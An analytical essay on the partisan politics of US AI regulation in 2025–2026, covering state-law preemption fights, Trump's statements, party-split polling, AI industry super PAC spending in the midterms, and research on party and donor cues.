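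Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The first widely reported vote on AI came that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Republican senator Ted Cruz had promoted the moratorium, but Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had turned against it. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* quotes her as saying that, until Congress passes a national law, "we can't block states from standing in the gap".

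Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Blackburn's argument left room for preemption once Congress had written its own protections, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium but did not give up on the idea.

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump responded in December with an executive order directing his chief science adviser and his AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needed Congress.

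Several Republicans resisted. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed preemption and promoted a state AI "bill of rights," which failed. In Utah, the White House told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill with transparency requirements. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from acting. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a federal testing program.

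On preemption, Republican voters could therefore follow Trump in supporting a single national rule, or side with DeSantis if they distrusted Washington.

### Trump's statements in fall 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that he also argued against comprehensive federal regulation, saying it would put American developers at a disadvantage to China. But that month his White House agreed to the safety accord with AI executives, and on October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", as the Washington Examiner reported.

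In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump could consistently doubt that AI will destroy humanity, accept light or voluntary safeguards, and oppose binding rules. But few voters follow every statement, and someone who heard only about the "hoax" received a very different cue from someone who heard only about guardrails.

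Many Republicans had not absorbed Trump's September message a day or two after he posted it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Asked about their own priority, 73% chose safety and 18% innovation. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure.

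The poll shows that people who approved of Trump in general did not necessarily approve of his AI policy. In Zaller's terms, many Republicans had not yet received the message, so the poll can't show whether they would have accepted it.

### Where the cues agreed and where they clashed

Republican candidates also contradicted Trump during the midterm campaign. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to "slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, rather than attacking Rogers's position on AI. That message can make a divided party look united, and in Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's experiment, arguments had less influence when the parties looked united.

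In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton campaigned on restricting chatbots' contact with minors, but ABC News reported that he had taken no position on the safety risks of advanced AI. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, proposed measures against job losses and tighter export controls on AI chips, and called for comprehensive federal rules.

Democrats in Congress mostly rejected national safeguards that they considered weaker than existing state laws. Politico found in spring 2026 that many of them wanted to see whether they won in November before advancing AI legislation. Waiting made strategic sense, but it left their voters with a clearer idea of what the party opposed than of what it would enact.

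| Question | Democratic officials | Republican officials |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking state AI laws | Mostly opposed | Trump and Cruz in favor; DeSantis and some Utah legislators opposed |
| Restraining advanced AI | Mostly favor federal rules, without a common program | Trump opposed to "robust" rules; Rogers for slowing down; Hawley for federal testing |
| Competing with China | Some want tighter controls on chip exports | Trump's main argument against regulation |
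| Data centers | Often critical; New York passed a moratorium | Trump in favor; Rogers for a one-year pause in Michigan |

Trump was most consistent about China. Even his acceptance of guardrails came with the condition that the United States must not fall far behind.

He supported data centers just as plainly, but other Republicans undercut that support. In August he wrote that communities opposing data centers "want to be backwards and poor". At the time, Jon Husted, a Republican senator running for reelection in Ohio, was sponsoring a bill to make data centers pay for the power and water they use. In November, opponents of data center development won nearly all the local ballot contests on the issue.

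### Concern about AI

Party differences in AI polls are much larger on some questions than on others. The longest series with results by party measures general worry about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report Pew surveys asking whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Among Democrats, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

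Overall public concern about AI fell only from 52% to 50% between 2023 and 2025 because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports 52% again in June 2026. Overall concern can therefore stay stable while the partisan gap grows.

By September 2026, the parties were divided over how serious the risks of AI are. That month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

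The partisan gap on whether AI is moving too fast may also have widened during the year, from 9 points in YouGov's May poll to 22 in the late September survey that Labow reports. If the two polls are comparable, Democrats stayed where they were and Republicans became 14 points less likely to say so, at about the time Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. But the surveys used different pollsters, samples and wording, which could account for much of the change.

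Opinion on AI had hardly sorted by party, as measured by how much knowing a stranger's party helps in guessing their answer. Suppose the stranger is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican. In the AP-NORC figures, majorities of both parties say AI is developing too fast, so the best guess is "yes" for everyone. That guess is right 65% of the time, and knowing the stranger's party doesn't improve it. On whether the risks are very serious, knowing the party raises the success rate from 59% to 62%. On whether the stranger approves of Trump's performance as president, it raises the rate from about 60% to 87%, using the figures in the September poll of likely voters.

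### Trust in the government to regulate

Trust in the government to regulate AI changed much more. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. Democrats had gone from 16 points less likely than Republicans to lack confidence to 13 points more likely.

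Democrats still seem to have faith in regulation itself. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 36% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the European Union.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Those who disapproved had not necessarily turned to his opponents, since more adults trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one.

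### Support for specific rules

Democrats and Republicans agree most when pollsters ask about a rule rather than anyone's performance. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports nearly identical support for an off switch and safety tests among likely voters in the two parties. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, found a somewhat larger gap on government review of the most advanced models, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The group ran its survey in June 2026, a few weeks after Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary steps by developers.

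Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts asked about strict regulation in general. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, party made no significant difference to the answers once they controlled for characteristics such as age, education and ideology. Since ideology and party overlap heavily, controlling for ideology may have removed some of the partisan difference.

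In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done enough about AI. The parties differed by 24 points in the share who said it had done too little, although ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes the shares as roughly equal.

| What pollsters asked about | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
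|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government is doing too little (University of Southern California) | October 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Strict regulation of AI (University of Massachusetts) | 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Formal review before release (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Guaranteed off switch (Tech.co) | 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
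| No building until AI is controllable (Tech.co) | 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release (Tech.co) | 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |

Wording probably explains part of the pattern. "The government has done too little" is partly a demand for rules and partly a criticism of whoever is in power. A "guaranteed off switch" sounds like common sense and is presented without a cost, so support could fall in both parties once voters heard what it would cost or which politicians opposed it.

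The widest agreement is on independent safety standards for AI companies, which 86% of respondents supported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if Republicans made up 40% of the sample and accounted for all of the other 14% of respondents, 65% of Republicans would still have supported the standards.

### Slowing down when China might not

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about AI regulation when a question mentions other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, six in ten Democrats said yes, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently.

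In the AP-NORC survey, where the parties agreed about human control, Republicans gave more priority than Democrats to competing with countries like China.

In May, Politico asked respondents to choose between safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, and beating China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters were evenly split, 42% to 42%. They may have adopted Trump's argument about China, or people who already agreed with it may have been more likely to join his movement.

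Concern about extinction was widespread by September. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites another Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But the same respondents were divided over whether to slow AI development and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

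Trump has been most consistent on China, which is also where Republicans differ most clearly from Democrats on AI policy. This fits research on party cues. But Republicans were wary of China before the dispute over AI, as the fight over TikTok showed, so the difference might have appeared even if Trump had never connected China with AI.

### Does trust follow the White House?

One explanation for these shifts is that people trust the government with AI when their own party runs it. If so, the gap between the parties should flip soon after the presidency changes hands and then stop growing, and the parties should differ little in their support for specific rules. The alternative is that voters are sorting by party over AI itself. In that case, the gap should keep growing under the same president, extend to support for specific rules, and outlast a change of government.

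Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, describes an automated survey that has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support passed Democrats' in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office, and stayed higher through May 2026. The timing suggests that Republicans were initially responding to winning the White House, since the new administration had not yet done anything. Jones suggests that support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power a person's party holds in the federal government.

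This survey includes only about 330 people each month, so the exact month of the crossover is uncertain. Because Jones interviews different people each day, the data also can't show whether individuals changed their minds about AI or changed their party.

Pew's surveys on trust show a similar pattern. By March 2025, two months into Trump's term, Democrats were already 18 points more likely than Republicans to distrust the United States to regulate AI. In February 2026, they were 13 points more likely to report low confidence. The two questions were worded differently, but nothing suggests that the gap kept growing after it reversed.

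The partisan gap also depends heavily on how directly a question refers to politicians. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, but 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. In the other surveys, they were at most 12 points apart on specific rules. Voters seem to disagree much more about which politicians should govern AI than about what the rules should be.

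The 65-point gap was still the smallest for any policy area in the survey, compared with 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation. About a quarter of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same job on AI, but only 7% thought so on immigration. Levendusky said of these results that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

The White House explanation fits less well with Pew's findings on confidence in AI companies, which don't change hands at an election. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans distrusted the companies almost equally, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more distrustful. Voters may have come to see the companies as Trump's allies. Even so, the partisan gap moved by 29 points on the government and only 13 on companies, so more than half of the change on the government was specific to it.

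The partisan gap on whether AI is moving too fast may have widened between May and September 2026. This is harder to explain, since the same president was in office in both months. If the change is real, it looks more like voters responding to new cues from Trump, and it could be an early sign of party sorting.

On balance, which party holds the White House explains most of the change in trust in the government on AI. General concern about AI may have begun to divide along party lines, but support for rules mostly had not. In 2027, Democrats will control Congress but not the presidency, which will help test whether trust depends on a party's overall power in Washington or on the president alone. Democrats' confidence in the government on AI should recover somewhat if overall power matters, and stay low if only the presidency does.

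### Experiments on political cues about AI

Polls can't separate the effect of cues from the values that lead people to choose a party. For example, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany were more favorable than other voters to moderating AI systems for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. The paper attributes this partly to signals from party elites, but people may also choose those parties because they already value such protections.

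An experiment could separate the two by randomly telling people that a party supports or opposes an AI law. Several experiments come close, but each changes something other than a party's position on an AI law. Mitts and Raviv (2024) study the influence of elites directly in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, and their work includes a systematic analysis of American news coverage.

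The largest of these studies, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used political statements without party labels. In late 2024, it randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

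The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who started out positive about the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out negative reacted more to the optimistic one. Party labels on the statements might have prevented this by giving people a reason to dismiss a message from the other side.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke had participants read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and answer questions about regulating AI. This can show whether people excuse misconduct by their own party, but not whether they would follow their party on a law. One sample of 1,477 people strongly preferred the Republican Party, rating it 5.4 out of 7 on average and the Democratic Party 2.45. About 41% of them agreed that the development and use of powerful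 AI should stop immediately for the time being. Reading about deception may have raised that figure, but the result suggests that many Republican sympathizers were open to a drastic restriction.

Partisan information can also change how people respond to an AI product. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A conversation that would otherwise have moved someone's belief by 10 points would have moved it by about 7 after the warning.

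The consultancy Engagious found a similar problem with human messengers. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a message that cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump. In a second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the new version was much more persuasive. However, news of the incident had spread between the two rounds, which may explain some of the improvement.

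Researchers could now use Trump's own statements to run a more direct experiment, modeled on Barber and Pope's. They could tell some Republicans that Trump doesn't mind guardrails and others that he opposes robust regulation, then ask both groups about the same bill. If AI resembled the issues in Barber and Pope's 2023 study, the groups would differ by about a fifth of the scale. The difference could be larger because fewer people have firm views on AI, or smaller because the two statements don't fully contradict each other.

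## What donors and AI companies signal

Voters can also take cues about AI from campaign donors. Money can change what politicians say, and voters may hear the new message without ever learning about the donor. News about the money can also be a cue. Someone who reads that a Trump ally is financing attacks on a Democrat who wants to regulate AI learns something about how the issue divides the parties, even if no politician has changed position.

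### The two main networks

AI donors worked mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and federal preemption of stricter state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the technology writer Molly White compiles from federal filings. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

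Public First, funded mainly by Anthropic, formed in response and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Former members of Congress from each party lead Public First's two arms.

The two networks' policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some rules, including protections for children online. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's parent organization, would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor persuaded lawmakers to weaken it.

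Meta funded its own groups, putting $45 million into a bipartisan project against state AI bills and $65 million into two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit parent, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it be used to influence candidates' elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition probably separates the company from campaigns less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, other donors' money is free for candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs.

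### What the totals count

Published totals for AI money differ widely, partly because some count pledges and others count spending. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs' filings add up to $80.8 million. An affiliated nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors may hold part of the difference. Some pledged money was also never given. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Brockmans stopped after giving half of the $50 million they had promised. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and their leading figures at over $180 million, including gifts to nonprofits.

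Spending on congressional races was much lower. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The widely quoted figure of $250 million combines AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes about $170 million of it to crypto, so AI accounts for less than a third. The most expensive defeat in the combined total, $64 million spent to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, was funded by crypto alone.

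### Which party got the money

The two networks appear to favor different parties. Most of Leading the Future's supportive spending went to Republicans, while Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that most of the Public First network's supportive spending went to Democrats.

| Spending on races | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
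| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million (50%) | $6.5 million (28%) |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million (28%) | $15.6 million (67%) |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million (4%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million (22%) | None |
| Share spent on Alex Bores | 22%, against him | 56%, for him |

One Democratic primary accounts for much of the contrast. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. The winner of the primary would almost certainly win the seat, so none of this money helped one party against the other. Excluding spending on Bores, Republicans accounted for 65% of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates and 73% of Public First's.

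The table leaves out some of Public First's later spending, which favored Democrats. In October it gave $3 million to a separate super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California Democrat and longtime advocate of AI safety. Including that sum would make the totals for the two parties nearly equal. Even so, knowing only that two-thirds of Public First's money supported Democrats would give a reader a misleading idea of how partisan it was.

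### Why the split matters

A donor who supports both parties gives politicians in each a reason to take the same position. Suppose each party has 100 legislators, and 50 in each favor preemption. A donor network that wins over 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans raises support to 70 in both parties. If it wins over 40 Republicans instead, support rises to 90 among Republicans and stays at 50 among Democrats. Both strategies gain 40 votes, but only the second makes the parties look different to voters.

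Voters have to notice a difference between the parties on AI before they can sort by party on the issue, so donations to both parties should slow sorting and one-sided donations should speed it up. A party that receives no money from a donor also has no donations to lose by attacking that donor.

Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates shifted further toward Republicans during 2026. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows 56% going to Republicans in a summer count. After that count, Republicans received about 75%. This may reflect which seats were available more than a change of strategy, since one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, accounts for $5.2 million of the final Republican total.

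### Ads that leave out AI

Most of this money bought ads that didn't discuss AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate, a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In the Illinois Democratic primaries, AI and crypto groups promised voters that their candidates would fight Trump (Fortune, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, has collected more than 175 ads by AI-funded groups for federal and state candidates, and most don't discuss AI (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

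Voters can't take a cue on AI from an ad about Trump. The ads reward or threaten politicians, and voters would notice the effect only later, when those politicians voted or spoke on AI. The networks also spent most heavily in primaries, where, according to the theory of policy demanders, organized groups should concentrate.

Some of Public First's ads connected AI to a party's existing causes. Its first campaigns supported two Republicans, praising Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China, according to The Spokesman-Review. In July the group announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). If Banda is right, such messages should make warnings about AI sound less Democratic.

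### How the candidates did

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First supported except Bores. These records are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The main crypto network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

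In the general election, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that contested general election races had received only 5% of AI groups' direct spending. In White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the results called by the morning after the election include nine competitive races with AI money:

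| Race | AI money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
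| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Lost |
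| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance favors stronger regulation. Later counts put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million or more.

Republicans lost eight of the nine races, but they also lost close races across the country that night, so a Republican with AI money may have been as likely to lose as one without it. Marques had money from the safety side and lost too, and Rogers wanted to slow AI down. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats in key contests, though very few voters named AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate. The results therefore can't show that voters rejected the industry's position or that its money hurt anyone.

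### Whether the money changed what politicians say

A politician might still have learned from Bores's defeat that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attack ads. But Micah Lasher, who won that primary, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told Fortune (2026) that he would not take his "cues" from either AI company. By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

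Other candidates campaigned against the money. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won a state Senate race while criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money", as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports.

In the fall, Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a supporter of strict rules, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Groups often support likely winners to gain access to them, so Moran's position may not have mattered much to the network. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

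Win rates are a poor measure of this kind of influence because they don't count cases such as a legislator quietly dropping a bill after meeting with a donor. A better test would compare how funded politicians' statements about AI changed after they received the money with how similar unfunded politicians' statements changed over the same months.

### When voters learn who paid

Robison's experiments show how news about donors can change a party's influence on its own supporters. The first three took place between November 2018 and April 2019 and included about 5,000 Democrats and Republicans. They read a news story about a proposal to move air traffic control to a private nonprofit or to change state taxes. Some saw no party positions. Others read that their own party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. Another group also read a short paragraph, added to those positions,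 suggesting that lobbying or donations lay behind their party's position.

Learning that their party supported the proposal raised people's own support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. When they also read about lobbying or donations, the increase was about half as large.

The third experiment varied who had influenced the party. Among Republicans, the cue's effect fell by 12 points when the donors were companies and by 8 when they were labor unions, although Republicans trust companies more than unions. Among Democrats, it fell by 5 points for unions and by 4 for companies, though the drop for companies could be due to chance. The estimates for individual donors are imprecise, but they show no sign that a donor from a party's own side reassures its voters.

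People who read about the donations still expected the policy to work about as well as people who read only the party's position did. The first group seems to have objected to how the party reached its decision. In the first two experiments, some people instead read that the party had consulted experts and the public, and they generally followed the party more.

The same drop did not appear in a fourth experiment, in September 2020. Support rose by 12 points with the party cue alone and by 10 with the added paragraph, a difference that chance could explain. Robison suggests that people may have been more eager to defend their party during a presidential campaign. Across all four experiments combined, the party cue raised support by 8 points on its own but by only 4 alongside a suggestion of lobbying or donations.

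If these results carry over to AI, they apply to both networks. A Republican who learns that Leading the Future's donors are behind the party's support for preemption would be less likely to follow the party on the issue, as would a Democrat who learns that an AI company is financing the party's case for safety rules. Anthropic's reputation for caution may not prevent this reaction among Democrats, since its critics say the rules it wants would help its business.

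News about donors' money can make an issue look more partisan and still slow the sorting of voters by party. Suppose Republican leaders endorse preemption, Democratic leaders oppose it, and each party's voters move 8 points toward their leaders. The partisan gap grows by 16 points. If voters in both parties suspect that donors bought their leaders' positions, and therefore move only half as far, the gap grows by 8 points.

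That calculation assumes that voters respond as strongly to their party's opposition as to its support. It also leaves out how people react to the other party's donors. Robison expected those donors to change people's views little, since people already have a reason to oppose a policy the other party supports, but did not test this. In the fourth experiment, a few hundred people read about the donations without seeing any party's position, and their support for the policy did not clearly fall. Attacks on donors may therefore weaken party leaders more than they reduce support for the policy.

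### Company reputations by party

Americans had begun to judge some AI companies along party lines by the spring of 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies, was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The average gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

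Brockman's donations to Leading the Future and to a pro-Trump group may have hurt OpenAI's reputation among Democrats. In June the company stressed that his work with Leading the Future was personal. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, so one executive's donations can't explain the whole change. Trump's return to office and his support for the industry probably affected views of all these companies.

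Anthropic's gap was only about 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The small gap is surprising given Anthropic's public dispute with the Trump administration, but many respondents may have known the brand without having followed the dispute. The company most closely associated with AI safety did not yet have a partisan reputation, so most voters would not have taken its name as a cue to side with either party.

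### How opponents used donors' party ties

Critics of the industry used its ties to Trump against it early on. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters. They found that 49% thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda on AI, while 13% thought families or workers benefited most. The project's director, Sacha Haworth, linked the result to technology companies' spending on Trump's campaign operation and White House ballroom, and predicted that voters would blame Trump for failing to protect them (Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*). The project campaigns on the issue and chose the questions, so the poll is better evidence of its strategy than of what voters were thinking about.

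Democrats also turned against Leading the Future. In September 2026, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse its money. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who had given the network $500,000, later regretted the donation, according to his spokesman. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won her race.

Opponents of regulation had similar material to use against the safety donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First had spent two-thirds of its money supporting Democrats and that Democratic organizers had founded Guardrails Alliance. But the clearest partisan attack in White's account of the competitive races was on politicians. In a Kansas ad, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that figures such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie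 Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". A Republican who saw the ad would learn to connect AI regulation with two of the most left-wing members of Congress, without hearing anything about Anthropic or Public First.

These attacks can also change where the money goes. If Democrats refuse donations from Leading the Future, the network can still run ads for them without their consent, but it has less reason to. Its spending would then favor Republicans more, which would make the criticism of its partisanship more accurate. Hashim and Irwin expected the network to regroup after the midterms with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028.

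## What news media and commentators pass on

A party cue can influence only the people it reaches. Few voters read press releases or watch committee hearings, so most learn where politicians stand on AI from journalists and commentators, who pass on some statements and ignore others. These choices also affect which politicians voters associate with an issue. If reporters covering Hawley and Blumenthal's AI testing bill mainly quoted Blumenthal, the Democrat, many voters would think of it as a Democratic bill.

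Skytte found that party references in a single article have modest effects. The effects can be much larger when hundreds of articles include such references, as the history of climate change suggests.

### Democratic cues and Republican doubt

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied why Republican voters had come to doubt climate science, which was commonly blamed on organized groups of skeptics or voters' own ideology. *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018) analyzed more than 8,000 newspaper, broadcast and cable stories. It found that coverage became more partisan as climate change became more prominent, but Democratic messages were more common and more consistent than Republican ones. Republicans who followed the news would therefore have heard the Democratic position more clearly than their own party's.

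In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula compared news coverage with public opinion over time. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They used automated text analysis to track party cues in the news, along with other possible causes of skepticism. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were related to cues from party elites, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula argue that the Democratic cues came first and that Republican doubt grew as a backlash against them.

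News and opinion can move together for other reasons. In 2009, for example, while Democrats were promoting a bill to limit emissions, a recession may have made voters less receptive to costly climate policies. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They concluded from all this evidence that voters take cues from the opposing party as well as from their own.

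Prominent support from one party can therefore repel the other party's voters, even if their own leaders say little. How often this happens is less clear, since Nicholson found this reaction in his experiments but Barber and Pope did not in theirs.

### How to count party cues in AI news

A researcher could start a similar count for AI by collecting stories and recording which parties and politicians they name. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) did this for the 2024 American election, using 18,368 news items from two months of coverage and classifying each mention as Democratic or Republican.

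Suppose a sample contains 1,000 stories about AI risk. Of these, 600 name no party or politician, 240 name only Democrats, 60 name only Republicans and 100 name both. So 40% of the stories give a party cue, and 75% of those present only one party. Democrats appear in 340 stories and Republicans in 160. Voters would reasonably conclude that AI risk was mostly a Democratic concern, even if equal numbers of senators from each party had spoken about it.

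The researcher would also need to record what each politician said, because a Republican who warns about AI and one who calls the warnings a hoax send opposite cues. Repeating the count monthly would show whether one-sided coverage came before or after a change in opinion. Jones's daily survey on support for AI development could provide the opinion data, though its monthly samples are small.

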